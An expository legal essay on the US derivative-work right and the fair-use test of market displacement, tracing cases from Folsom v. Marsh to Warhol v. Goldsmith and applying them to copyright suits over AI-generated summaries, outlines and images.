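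This reply is weaker than it looks, because publishers have to decide before they know which books will succeed. Suppose a publisher pays 100 each for ten novels, and one earns 800 while the other nine earn nothing. The publisher has spent 1,000 and earned 800. If a studio then pays 400 for the film rights to the successful novel, the publisher makes a profit on the ten and can afford to take the same risk again. Averaged over the ten books, these figures give the sales of 80 and the licence of 40 in the table. The successful novel covered its own cost without the licence, but the publisher might have bought fewer manuscripts without the hope of one.

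The evidence on how often this happens is thin. Abramowicz considers Laura Hillenbrand, who wrote the bestselling racehorse biography *Seabiscuit*. She said that she had not thought of a film when she drew up her proposal, which suggests that she would have written the book without film rights. But she had a film contract before she wrote it, and Abramowicz thinks it plausible that she then put more work into the research. He also imagines a market in which every book loses money but sales reveal which stories would make profitable films. Nobody would publish books there if any studio could film the successful ones for free. He doubts that real publishing is much like this, since many books make money.

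Samuelson thinks the derivative-work right gives a real incentive to create some kinds of work. Films cost so much that producers count on sequels and merchandise when they decide what to make. Songwriters seldom expect to earn much from sheet music and rely on recordings and performances instead. But she thinks people often overstate the incentive, since many novelists and scholars write without considering derivative works. Bambauer (2008) goes further and concludes that giving owners control over derivative works is economically unjustified and even harmful.

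The table also overstates what the right is worth to the author. If anyone could film her novel, a studio might still pay her to authorise its version, because many of her readers would prefer an authorised one. Trademark law would stop other filmmakers from pretending to have her approval. If a studio paid her 15 for that approval, the exclusive right would add 25 to her income instead of 40.

The right burdens later writers, but it does not block every sequel. If another writer expects to make a profit of 20 from a sequel, he can offer the author part of it, and an author who cares only about money should accept. The sequel won't be published if she refuses on principle, asks too much or never answers his letters. Bracha thinks the burden falls most heavily on unconventional works. A writer with a small audience can rarely afford a licence, though he may need to rework famous characters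 to make his point, and he is unlikely to earn much from adaptations of his own books.

Even if the incentive is real, it does not justify Chafee's principle that authors should control every channel. Bracha questions why an author should capture a work's whole value to society. One person's use of a novel leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so nobody has to ration access to it, as they would with a pasture. The remaining reasons for exclusive rights are to encourage writing and to pay authors fairly, and he argues that neither requires an author to receive all the money anyone could make from the book. Goldstein's version has the same difficulty if "all markets" means every conceivable one, but it is much more convincing for the films and translations that a publisher can foresee when it decides what to pay for a manuscript.

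### Wasteful races to adapt the same work

Abramowicz does not think incentives alone can justify the right, because it probably prevents more works than it encourages. If anyone could write about Harry Potter, amateurs would produce many sequels, and several studios might film each book. He defends the right because it prevents these adaptations, which would compete with one another for the same audience. He thinks they would rarely take many sales from the original book.

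He borrows the argument from the economics of gold rushes. Suppose a mine holds gold worth $100,000 and anyone who spends $1,000 on equipment gets an equal share. People will keep joining until there are a hundred of them, each spending $1,000 to collect $1,000. Together they have spent as much as the gold is worth, so society is no richer than if nobody had found the mine. A single owner would dig out the gold at the lowest cost.

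A popular novel could attract studios in the same way. Abramowicz imagines a studio choosing between another Harry Potter film and a film about a new character. Without the derivative-work right, the studio will make the Potter film if it expects even slightly more profit from it. But many viewers would have been almost as happy with an existing Potter film, so the new one would take much of its profit from other studios. A film about the new character would have given the public more variety. Studios would also rush to release their Potter films first, and make worse films as a result. With the right, Rowling could take her time and choose one studio.

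The film adaptations of *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, a novel with no copyright owner, give the theory mixed support. Two appeared within a year of each other, *Dangerous Liaisons* in 1988 and *Valmont* in 1989, much as Abramowicz would predict. But *Cruel Intentions* (1999) moved the story to rich teenagers in modern Manhattan and aimed at a different audience. A single copyright owner might have licensed only one of the three.

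Abramowicz concedes that the right also has drawbacks. Owners may charge more for adaptations than they could if they faced competition, and they may allow too few because they cannot collect the full value of a new version to the public. He thinks these losses are probably small and that Congress has plausibly struck the right balance, but he calls the underlying question empirical.

Bracha objects that the right only moves the race to an earlier stage. If the owner of a hit also owns all its spin-offs, a hit is worth more, and more people will spend money trying to produce one. He compares this to mending a hole in the floor "by sawing a hole around it". He would rather weaken adapters' rights, so that there is less to race for. Abramowicz had partly anticipated the objection. He notes that a patent goes to one inventor and shuts out the rest, but a novelist gains little by finishing first,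 because copyright leaves open countless ways to write about the same theme.

Bracha's objection is also hard to reconcile with his other argument, because if income from spin-offs hardly affects what people write, it can hardly cause a wasteful rush to write. He could answer that the money changes how much companies spend on works they would have produced anyway, for example on stars and advertising. That seems possible for Hollywood films but much less likely for most novels.

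Abramowicz's theory also justifies less than the right now covers. It explains why one studio should control the films of a new bestseller, but not why an author should be able to block the only sequel anyone has proposed to a fifty-year-old novel, since a single sequel duplicates nothing. He acknowledges that copyright law could allow such works, but doubts that the benefit would justify the expense and uncertainty of deciding case by case.

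### Authors' personal interests and fair shares

J. D. Salinger never wrote a sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye* and did not want anyone else to write one. When Fredrik Colting wrote a novel that imagined the book's hero sixty years later, Salinger sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court lifted a temporary ban on Colting's novel because the trial judge had applied the wrong test for granting one, but it thought Salinger would probably win. Salinger evidently cared more about what happened to his character than about money, since he had turned down the income from sequels for decades.

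The derivative-work right can protect an interest of this kind. In 1976 the British comedy group Monty Python used the copyright in its scripts against the American network ABC, which had cut the group's programmes for broadcast without permission. The appeals court treated the cuts as an infringement. Viewers might have blamed the group for jokes that no longer made sense, and a licence fee would not have repaired that harm.

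Bracha doubts that such an interest can justify the right, because authors can sell the right. He argues that if an author's bond with her work is so personal that nobody else should interfere with it, a right she can sell to a studio for its market value is a poor way to protect that bond. The right also outlasts the author. Margaret Mitchell died in 1949, and a bank acting as trustee for her family sued in 2001 over Alice Randall's retelling of *Gone with the Wind* from a slave's point of view. The Berne Convention protects the personal interest separately, by requiring member states to let authors object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation, even after they have sold their other rights. American law gives this kind of right only to the makers of certain works of visual art.

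Samuelson also discusses fairness as a reason for the right. In 1991 Joni Mitchell turned W. B. Yeats's poem "The Second Coming" into a song. Yeats surely did not have song royalties in mind when he wrote it, so they could not have been an incentive. Yet if the poem had still been in copyright, it would seem unjust for Mitchell to keep everything the song earned, because part of its appeal came from Yeats's words. Samuelson suggests that Congress wanted to protect all authors from such losses, including those who had not anticipated adaptations. She also warns that judges should not let this reasoning outweigh competition and the free expression of later writers.

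Fairness seems a better argument for sharing the money than for letting an author forbid the new work. Samuelson proposes letting writers like Colting publish if they share their revenue with the owner of the original. Alternatively, she would expand fair use when an author has gone many years without producing or licensing a sequel. The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld suggests dividing the profits. Abramowicz replies that if anyone may make an adaptation, competition will reduce the average profit to nothing, so the author may get very little. Sharing revenue would avoid this problem, because a film that only breaks even still earns revenue. But somebody would have to decide how much of each film's revenue was due to the book.

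### Proposals for a narrower right

Most scholars who criticise the right would limit it instead of abolishing it. Samuelson would confine it to the nine examples in the statute and their close relatives. She finds that the examples all serve markets that an author could clearly foresee. None merely supplements the original, like the answer sheets that the drafters refused to cover. Only some pose much risk of displacing the original, but unauthorised versions of every kind except sound recordings are likely to displace authorised ones. Sound recordings are an exception because the law lets others record a song for a set fee once it has been recorded with permission.

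The drafting history supports her reading. Publishers' associations feared that judges would use the listed examples to narrow the right, so they wanted to replace "such as", which introduces the list, with "including but not limited to". The drafters kept "such as". Her approach would still leave room for argument. Sequels, for example, are not on the list, but she thinks the right should generally cover them because they are aimed at the original's readers and can spoil the market for an authorised sequel. She regards the *Seinfeld* decision as the fullest application of Chafee's principle, and as one of the cases in which courts have read the right too broadly.

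Gervais, in *The Derivative Right, or Why Copyright Law Protects Foxes Better than Hedgehogs*, asks whether the later creator took what made the first work original and then transformed it. He separates two reasons why a new version may be lawful. A new version of a novel does not infringe if the changes are so fundamental that only the novel's idea remains. If it keeps the novel's expression, its writer may still have a defence of transformative fair use. The distinction matters in court because the defendant bears the burden of proof only for fair use. Judges must still decide how much change is fundamental, which is the difficulty Learned Hand described in *Nichols*.

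Bracha would turn the derivative-work right into a right of adaptation, partly to defeat broad claims against AI companies. The right would cover a new version only if it communicates the whole of the earlier work, or a primary part of it, in a new medium. He models this on translation, treating a change of language as a change of medium. He points out that nobody would call a book a translation of *Gone with the Wind* unless it conveyed that novel. A film of the novel would plainly qualify, but a quiz book about it probably would not, because it takes scattered details.

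His rule is simpler than Samuelson's, but it does not fit the statute perfectly. He says the statute's listed examples easily fit the rule, but Samuelson observes that abridgments and condensations are normally in the same medium as the original. The word "medium" can also be read very broadly. In 2017 a New York federal court that he praises ruled against another of Colting's projects, illustrated children's guides to famous novels, because the guides "basically retell the story of plaintiffs' works in another medium", even though both the novels and the guides were printed books.

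Bracha's proposal might also change less than it appears to. A sequel to *The Lost Night* would not retell the novel, so it would fall outside his adaptation right. But Abramowicz points out that American courts already read the reproduction right broadly enough to cover characters and detailed plots. Bartz could therefore still sue the sequel's writer for copying her characters, unless courts narrowed the reproduction right too.

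British law has had a closed list of adaptations for over a century. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an adaptation of a novel means a translation, a dramatisation or a version that tells the story wholly or mainly in pictures. For music, it means an arrangement or a transcription. Australia has a similar list. Goold compares the American definition to a ban on driving dangerously, which a judge has to interpret, and the British one to a speed limit. German law is closer to the American approach and covers adaptations and other transformations in general, though since 2021 it has expressly excluded new works that keep a sufficient distance from the original.

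Goold argues that the United States should copy the British approach. Congress chose an open definition in 1976 so that the law could cover adaptations nobody had yet thought of. He thinks the open definition has let owners keep valuable new works off the market and has made disputes slower and more expensive. British lawmakers feared that a general right would grow too broad, so they left other parts of copyright law to deal with new kinds of adaptation. A British writer can so more easily tell whether something counts as an adaptation, but may still infringe by copying a substantial part of the original. Goold finds that the two countries treat supplementary works and the mounting of pictures differently, but sequels, prequels and remixes in much the same way.

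## The test of whether a new work displaces the original

A fair-use case often depends on whether the new work displaces the original or a version that its owner would ordinarily license. Both the first factor, the purpose of the use, and the fourth, its effect on the market, bear on this question, because a work that serves the same purpose as the original is more likely to take its customers. Courts do not count the sales a novel loses when a critic shows that it is bad, but they may count lost licensing fees for versions that its author has never sold.

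### Washington's letters and Ford's memoirs

The test comes from a dispute over George Washington's letters. In the 1830s Jared Sparks published a life of Washington and eleven volumes of his papers, 6,763 pages in all. In 1840 Charles Upham published a two-volume biography for school libraries that told Washington's story mostly through his own letters. Of its 866 pages, 353 matched passages in Sparks's edition. Those passages made up 41 per cent of Upham's book but at most about 5 per cent of Sparks's edition.

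In *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841), Upham's side argued that he had chosen only what a biographer needed and had written a new work. Justice Joseph Story, who decided the case for the federal circuit court in Massachusetts, called the book "exceedingly valuable" but barred it from including the letters that Sparks had been the first to print. He reasoned that a reviewer may quote a book at length to criticise it, but not so much that people read the review instead of the book. He told judges to consider the purpose of the borrowing, the amount and value of the material, and how far the new work might reduce the original's profits or "supersede the objects" of the original, which roughly means to serve the same purpose in its place. The four statutory factors grew out of this list.

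Few readers can have been choosing between Sparks's twelve volumes on Washington and Upham's short biography for schools, and Story mentioned no lost sales. He reasoned that if Upham could take 319 letters, a second bookseller could take 500 and a third 1,000, until the copyright was worth nothing. Bracha (2008), in *Commentary on Folsom v. Marsh (1841)*, suggests that Sparks also had a more immediate worry, that Upham's book would compete with a planned abridgment of his own biography.

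In Bracha's view, Story shifted attention from what the later writer contributed to what the original was worth. Story still accepted Lord Hardwicke's rule on fair abridgments, but Patry (2005) observes in *Fair Use and Fair Abridgment* that lawyers today would call such an abridgment an infringing derivative work.

Displacement was much easier to see in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). In 1979 someone secretly gave *The Nation*, a political weekly, the unpublished memoirs of former President Gerald Ford. *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print the first excerpt, on Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. Before *Time* could do so, *The Nation* published an article of about 2,250 words that quoted some 300 words from the 200,000-word manuscript. *Time* then cancelled its excerpt and refused to pay the remaining $12,500.

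The Supreme Court rejected fair use by six votes to three. *The Nation* could report the facts Ford disclosed, but it had also used his words, including passages the Court considered the heart of the book. *Time* was paying for those passages. The article cost the publisher a fee from *Time*, and hardly any later case offers such clear evidence of a lost sale.

### Losses from criticism and losses from substitution

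In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew offered to pay for permission to parody Roy Orbison's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman". The song's publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused, but the group released its version anyway and had sold nearly 250,000 copies by the time Acuff-Rose sued. An appeals court ruled for the publisher, partly because it presumed that commercial copying harms the original's market.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the presumption that commercial copying harms the market for the original. That presumption makes sense when a company sells exact copies of a whole work, since buyers will take the copy instead, but it makes less sense for a parody. Someone who wants Roy Orbison's romantic ballad is unlikely to be satisfied with 2 Live Crew's bawdy version.

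A parody can still hurt the original by making it look ridiculous. The Court compared this harm to that of a savage theatre review and held that copyright gives no remedy for it. Suppose a parody cuts a novel's sales from 10,000 to 8,000 copies. If 1,500 people lost interest because the parody made the novel look silly, and 500 bought the parody as a replacement, only the 500 lost sales count as harm under copyright law.

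The U.S. Supreme Court also limited the markets in which an owner's losses count. These include the market for the original and markets for versions that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop". Criticism is excluded because authors rarely license attacks on their own work. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in a separate opinion, warned against requiring permission because an owner may have a private interest in suppressing criticism that the public would benefit from hearing.

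But 2 Live Crew's song was also a rap record. Music publishers license new versions in other styles, and another rap group had asked Acuff-Rose for such a licence. If listeners who wanted a rap "Pretty Woman" were content with the parody, Acuff-Rose might lose fees from a non-parody rap version. Neither side had offered evidence about this, and the burden of proof was on 2 Live Crew, so the Court sent the case back for more evidence. The parties settled in 1996, and no court determined how large the market for a rap version was.

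Any harm to the market for rap versions would have been hard to measure, because the same recording was both a parody and a rap song. The Court suggested looking at how much of a work is parody and how much is copying. A work that is plainly a parody and borrows little is unlikely to displace anything, while one that borrows extensively and adds a few jokes might.

The purpose of the use also matters because some purposes require copying. A parodist has to copy some of the original, or nobody will recognise the target. A satirist who borrows a famous song to mock politicians could have written a new one, so he needs a better reason for using somebody else's. But the Court was prepared to accept a weaker connection with the original when the new work was unlikely to displace it.

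Copying does not become fair just because it benefits the original work. The Court gave the example of a film producer who uses an obscure song without permission and turns it into a hit. The composer gains, but the producer should still have paid for the song.

### A market the owner has not entered

*The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a 132-page book by Beth Golub, asked fans 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, such as which profession George claims to impress a woman. The questions drew on 84 of the 86 episodes broadcast by then. Nobody showed that the book had drawn viewers away from the programme. The programme's audience grew after the book came out, the network gave away copies as promotion, and the show's executive producer called it "a fun little book".

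The production company, Castle Rock, nevertheless won $403,000 and an order that the publisher destroy its remaining copies. Walker (1998), writing for the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the judgment in *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc*. Because the show's writers had invented the facts that the questions tested, Golub had copied expression. Her lawyers said the book exposed the programme's emptiness. Walker pointed to the back cover, which invited fans to satisfy their "between-episode cravings", and concluded that the book repackaged *Seinfeld* to entertain the people who already watched it.

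Castle Rock had licensed one companion book, turned down many other proposals and shown little interest in quizzes. Walker did not think this mattered. He reasoned that a television producer would generally develop or license a product like a quiz book, and that the owner was entitled to leave that market empty. Otherwise, artists who chose not to sell many spin-offs would lose control over them.

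This reasoning protects an author like J. D. Salinger, who wanted no sequels. But it stretches the idea of displacement, since Golub's book took the place of a product that did not exist and that Castle Rock might never have made. The book's lack of a critical purpose supports the decision better than the claim that it caused a loss.

### Whether a lost licence fee is a loss

If owners can lose money in markets they have never entered, their losses have no obvious limit. Suppose a historian quotes a page of a novel without paying, and the novelist says this cost her the $200 she would have charged. She could have insisted on payment only if he needed permission, and he needed permission only if the use was unfair. Counting the $200 as harm therefore assumes the use was unfair, which is what she has to show. Lawyers call this the circularity objection. An owner could in theory charge for every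 use, so if courts accepted the novelist's argument, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

Courts have responded by counting lost fees only from some markets. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), heard by the same New York appeals court, an oil company's scientist had photocopied eight articles from a chemistry journal for his files. An agency, the Copyright Clearance Center, already sold licences for photocopying the journal. The majority acknowledged the danger of circular reasoning and said that lost fees count only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. It thought the agency had made photocopying such a market. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because he thought this market would fully develop only if courts first rejected fair use, so it could not be a reason for rejecting fair use.

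An owner also cannot turn a transformative use into a licensing market just by offering licences for it. The New York court applied this rule in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher asked to reproduce seven Grateful Dead concert posters in a 480-page illustrated history of the band. It could not agree on a fee with the owner and printed them anyway, at a much reduced size. The owner licensed its images, but the court refused to count the lost fee as market harm. It considered the use transformative because the posters were made to advertise concerts and the book used them as historical evidence.

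These rules avoid circular reasoning as long as a court can judge the purpose of a use without first asking whether anyone pays for it. That is fairly easy for translations, which publishers have paid for since the nineteenth century, and for hostile reviews, which they have not paid for. It is harder for new uses, where custom is still forming. Cautious companies may buy licences they do not need, and copyright owners can later cite those payments as proof of a market. The Supreme Court reduced this risk slightly in *Campbell* by refusing to treat 2 Live Crew's offer to pay as an admission that it needed permission. In a 2026 brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, relied on existing licences for AI training as proof of a market.

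### Copying for a search engine and a phone

In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the New York court accepted the copying of entire books. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, many of them still in copyright, without asking the authors. Anyone could search the collection for a word and see up to three extracts per book, each about an eighth of a page long. Google permanently blocked some extracts on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no extracts from books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. Even with a great deal of work, the authors' side could recover no more than 16 per cent of a book, in scattered fragments.

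Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had introduced the word "transformative" into fair-use law, held that the search tool was fair use. He accepted that authors might lose some sales because of it. A student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio could find the year, 1921, in an extract from a biography and never buy the book. But the student would have taken a fact, which the biographer did not own. A lost sale weighs much against fair use only if the customer is getting the author's expression elsewhere. Leval also rejected the authors' claim to lost licence fees for search, because their copyrights gave them no control over the kind of information about their books that the tool supplied.

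*Google v. Oracle* (2021) arose from Google's Android system for phones. Google wanted programmers who knew the Java language to be able to use familiar commands, so it copied about 11,500 lines of Java code that named and organised those commands and wrote its own code to carry them out. Oracle, which had bought Java's developer, Sun Microsystems, sued for billions of dollars. The Supreme Court ruled six to two for Google.

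The majority thought a jury could reasonably have found that Android did not displace Java. Sun had repeatedly failed to break into the modern phone market, and it stood to gain if more programmers learned its commands. Google had made a great deal of money from Android, but the Court thought much of the copied code's value came from the time programmers had spent learning it. The Court also repeated the warning about circularity. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, pointed to customers that Oracle had already lost or nearly lost. Amazon had used Android's free availability to negotiate a 97.5 per cent discount on its Java licence, and Samsung's contract had fallen from $40 million to about $1 million.

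Oracle lost even though Thomas's figures are better evidence of displacement than anything in the *Seinfeld* case, which Castle Rock won. Much of the difference in outcome comes from the kind of work involved. Programmers need shared commands to make their software work together, and the Court said that copyright may protect artistic material more strongly than functional material, so the Oracle decision is a weak guide for novels.

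### "Transformed" and "transformative"

The statute gives authors control over versions in which their work is "transformed". But since *Campbell*, courts have favoured unlicensed uses that are "transformative", which the Supreme Court described in that case as adding "new expression, meaning, or message". Most films of novels do that. If that description were a complete test, a director's thorough changes to a novel would make his film the kind of work the author controls, but would also give him a strong argument that he did not need her permission.

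The conflict matters because the word "transformative" often decides cases. In *Fair Use*, a summary of his research, Sag reports that transformative use is central to predicting who wins. Walker had noticed the problem in the *Seinfeld* case and answered that a derivative work puts the original into a new form without giving it a transformative purpose, so turning a comedy into a quiz was not enough to make the use transformative.

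The U.S. Supreme Court took up this question in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), a case about a portrait of the musician Prince. Lynn Goldsmith photographed Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist, Andy Warhol, use the photograph for a single illustration. Warhol made the illustration and fifteen more pictures that Goldsmith didn't know about. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue. Goldsmith received nothing for that use, although *People* magazine had paid her $1,000 to use one of her photographs in its own tribute.

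A trial judge found fair use, reasoning that Warhol had turned a vulnerable young man into an icon. An appeals court reversed, and the foundation asked the Supreme Court to review only the first factor. Seven of the nine justices sided with Goldsmith. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had decided the *Seinfeld* case as a trial judge, wrote the majority opinion. She argued that if new meaning were enough, transformative use would override the derivative-work right, since sequels, musicals and films all add meaning. The film of Alice Walker's *The Color Purple* may be an artistic achievement, but its makers still needed a licence. She concluded that the degree of change "must go beyond that required to qualify as a derivative".

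To decide whether a new work displaces the original, a court compares the purpose of the particular use with the purpose of the original. It weighs any difference against the commercial nature of the use and asks whether the later artist had a good reason to copy that original. Magazines used both Goldsmith's photographs and *Orange Prince* to illustrate stories about Prince, and the Warhol foundation licensed *Orange Prince* for a fee. The foundation did not suggest that Warhol was commenting on the photograph.

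Using the same picture may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested that its analysis might change if an art magazine printed *Orange Prince* beside an article about Warhol. It also contrasted the portrait with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans. Warhol copied a label designed to sell soup so that he could comment on consumer culture, and he needed a familiar label to do so. But if the foundation licensed one of those paintings to a soup company as its logo, the painting would serve largely the same purpose as the label. The justices did not decide whether Warhol had been free to make, show or sell the original Prince pictures.

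Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the majority had ignored what Warhol added. "If Warhol does not get credit for transformative copying, who will?" she asked, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Dissent Says SCOTUS Ruling Against Warhol Foundation on Fair Use* (2023). She argued that a magazine editor would see at once that the two portraits were not interchangeable. She also pointed out that Titian reworked a nude by Giorgione, Manet reworked Titian's, and Francis Bacon reworked Velázquez's portrait of a pope. She feared that the decision would make such borrowing harder.

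Kagan wanted new expression to count in the later artist's favour under the first factor. A court could still find under the fourth factor that a studio's unlicensed film had displaced a licensed one. Sotomayor replied that other magazines had chosen quite different photographs of Prince for their tributes, and all of them served the same purpose. Nor could an editor's preference settle whether two works served different purposes, because *The New Yorker* might prefer an unauthorised sequel to the original story.

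Both justices would make a studio pay to adapt a novel. They disagree about works like *Orange Prince*, which have a new meaning and a similar market but do not comment on what they copy. Kagan's approach depends more on evidence about customers, which the lower courts read differently in this case. The trial judge found no threat to Goldsmith's market, while the appeals court noted that she and the foundation had both licensed pictures of Prince to magazines.

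Sotomayor's approach protects the derivative-work right better, but the result depends on how a court describes each work's purpose. The two pictures have the same purpose if it is described as illustrating a magazine about Prince, but different purposes if Warhol's is described as presenting Prince as an icon. Sotomayor admitted that a more specific description was possible but considered the difference too small to matter. Learned Hand faced the same difficulty in *Nichols* when he separated a play's ideas from its expression. Ochoa (2023) takes the view stated in his title, *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*.

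### One novel and five later works

Suppose that five people use Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* without asking her.

| Later work | What it might displace | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A German translation | A licensed German edition | Infringes |
| A sequel with the same characters | A sequel by Bartz or a writer she chose | Probably infringes |
| A parody of the novel | Little, if readers want it for the jokes | Probably fair |
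| A review with quotations | Little, if the quotations are short | Fair |
| A searchable index with brief extracts | Little, if nobody can read the book through it | Probably fair |

A German translation of Bartz's novel would hardly affect English sales, but novelists ordinarily sell German rights. Under the reasoning in the *Seinfeld* case, it would not matter that Bartz had not yet sold hers. The translator chooses every German word, but readers want the translation for the same reason others want the original. A scholar who translated two paragraphs to criticise Bartz's style would have a much stronger claim to fair use.

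The sequel might even lead some readers to buy *The Lost Night*, but that would not excuse the sequel, just as a film's success does not excuse a producer who never paid for a song in it. The sequel's writer could avoid the problem by inventing new characters and keeping only the novel's premise.

The parody could put the heroine through increasingly silly revelations to make fun of how Bartz constructs a mystery. It could copy enough of the plot and characters for readers to recognise the target, and Bartz could not complain if customers no longer took her novel seriously. Her case would be stronger if the parody retold the whole story with a few added jokes, since some people might then read it as a thriller, or if the writer borrowed her characters only to mock something else, such as social media. Alice Randall's *The Wind Done Gone* shows how much a critical retelling can borrow. It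 reused characters and scenes from *Gone with the Wind* to attack that novel's portrayal of slavery, and in 2001 an appeals court lifted a ban on its publication.

A reviewer may quote 300 words of a novel's dialogue to show that it is wooden, even if the review ruins the book's sales. But no number of words is always safe. A magazine that obtained the manuscript before publication and printed the 300 words in which the heroine learns the truth would be much closer to the position of *The Nation*.

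The index requires a copy of the entire novel, but its users see only where a name occurs and a line or two around it, so they could not read *The Lost Night* that way. The operator would lose this advantage if it let them open whole chapters. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against a company that recorded television broadcasts and made them searchable, because its subscribers could also watch clips up to ten minutes long.

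## When an output of a model is a derivative work

Someone who has a model translate Andrea Bartz's *The Lost Night* into German and sells the result is in the same legal position as a human translator who sells a translation, and Bartz would probably win a lawsuit against either. Most disputes over AI output are less clear. Some authors and artists have even claimed that everything a model produces is a derivative of their works, whether or not it resembles any of them.

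### The claim that every output is derivative

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued three companies over AI image generators, among them Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. They alleged that every image Stable Diffusion made was a derivative work, because it was "derived exclusively from the latent images", by which they meant compressed copies of the training pictures. Bracha points out that the artists also admitted that no output was likely to closely match any particular training picture. Later that year the novelist Paul Tremblay and other writers made the same claim about the text that OpenAI's language models produce.

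The statute's wording gives the theory some support. It defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", and a model's output depends on weights that a developer fitted to existing works. Gervais predicted in 2022 that copyright owners would bring such claims. He took them more seriously than Bracha does, but he also warned of significant pitfalls in the case law. His test for derivative works would defeat most of these claims, because if an image resembles no particular picture, nobody can show that it took what made any one picture original.

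Bracha gives the example of a generated picture of two footballers chasing a ball. It shares features with a photograph in the training data, such as the players' arrangement around the ball, but thousands of other photographs have them too. He accepts that the model derived these patterns partly from the photograph. But they are too general to be anyone's expression, and a derivative work must contain some expression from the original. In his view, the plaintiffs are using the derivative-work right to claim material that copyright deliberately leaves free.

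The courts have agreed so far. Judge William Orrick, who is hearing the artists' case in San Francisco, dismissed the claim in October 2023. He found it implausible that every training picture was under copyright, and he doubted that a narrower claim could succeed unless the artists showed some similarity between an output and their own work. In February 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the writers' version. The writers had argued that they did not need to show similarity because OpenAI had copied their books directly. She replied that they had not identified any output that resembled the books, and they left the claim out of their next complaint. Another California judge had already rejected the claim in a suit against Meta. These rulings fit *Litchfield v. Spielberg*, which in 1984 required substantial similarity for derivative works.

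The theory would also have had strange results. If every output were a derivative of everything in the training data, a tenant who used ChatGPT to write to his landlord would be adapting millions of works, and any of their authors could forbid the letter.

Both lawsuits continue on other grounds. PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) that the artists still have copyright claims against four companies. On 29 September 2027 Orrick will hear arguments on whether the artists can sue on behalf of others and whether either side should win without a trial. He has set no trial date. Tremblay's suit moved to New York in 2025 and is now part of the combined litigation against OpenAI.

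An author who wants to sue over a model's output must therefore identify specific outputs. Even then, the parties may disagree about what is in dispute. In October 2026, a California judge hearing music publishers' claims against Anthropic over song lyrics complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

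### Summaries and outlines of books

The Authors Guild and a group of novelists presented ChatGPT outputs to the court in their suit against OpenAI, which is part of the same New York litigation. ChatGPT had written a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and outlined an alternative sequel to his *A Clash of Kings*, titled "A Dance with Shadows". The outline added a new claimant to the throne, Lady Elara, to the world and ruling families Martin had invented.

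On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein denied OpenAI's request to dismiss the claims over output. He applied the ordinary test of substantial similarity and concluded that a jury could find the summary similar enough to the novel, because it repeated the plot, characters and themes and conveyed the overall feel. He did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed, and he left fair use for later.

The ruling has precedents. In 1993 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the publisher of a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* that retold episodes in great detail. A writer also cannot defend an outline on the grounds that it is short or adds new events, as shown by the case over Timothy Anderson's outline for a *Rocky* film.

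The drafters of the 1976 Act took "summaries" out of the definition of a derivative work but left in "abridgments" and "condensations". This suggests that describing a book is not automatically the same as adapting it. Three sentences about noble families fighting over a throne would repeat little more than George R. R. Martin's premise, while an account that follows his characters from scene to scene takes his expression.

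Stein's reasoning is less convincing where it relies on themes and overall feel. Copyright does not protect a theme, and almost any competent summary conveys something of a book's feel. If that were enough, many encyclopedia articles about novels would infringe unless they were fair use. Many would be, because few people who want to read a long fantasy novel would accept a one-page summary instead. OpenAI may have a harder time defending the outline of a sequel, because Martin could license a sequel himself and a user could ask the model to expand the outline, chapter by chapter, into a complete book.

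An English court would probably reach the same issue by another route. A prose summary is not on the British list of adaptations, so Martin would have to show that ChatGPT had copied a substantial part of his novel.

### Answers based on news articles

Publishers face an additional difficulty with summaries of news, because anyone may repeat the facts in an article. But it is often easier to show where such a summary came from, because many chatbots use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) describes how it works. The system converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with similar lists for stored documents. It then adds the closest passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. If those passages include a publisher's article, the publisher does not have to trace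 the article through the model's billions of weights.

In *Advance Local v. Cohere*, publishers including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and the *Toronto Star* sued Cohere, a Canadian developer, over answers that copied or closely paraphrased their articles. Cohere argued that its summaries took only facts. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, refused to dismiss the claim because she thought a jury could find that some of the answers went well beyond the facts and followed the articles' wording and structure.

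Seven months earlier Stein had dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, over short bullet-point summaries of its reports. The summaries differed from the originals in tone, length and sentence structure. The two decisions are consistent, because a publisher can pursue a claim over a chatbot's retelling of its article but not over a list of what happened.

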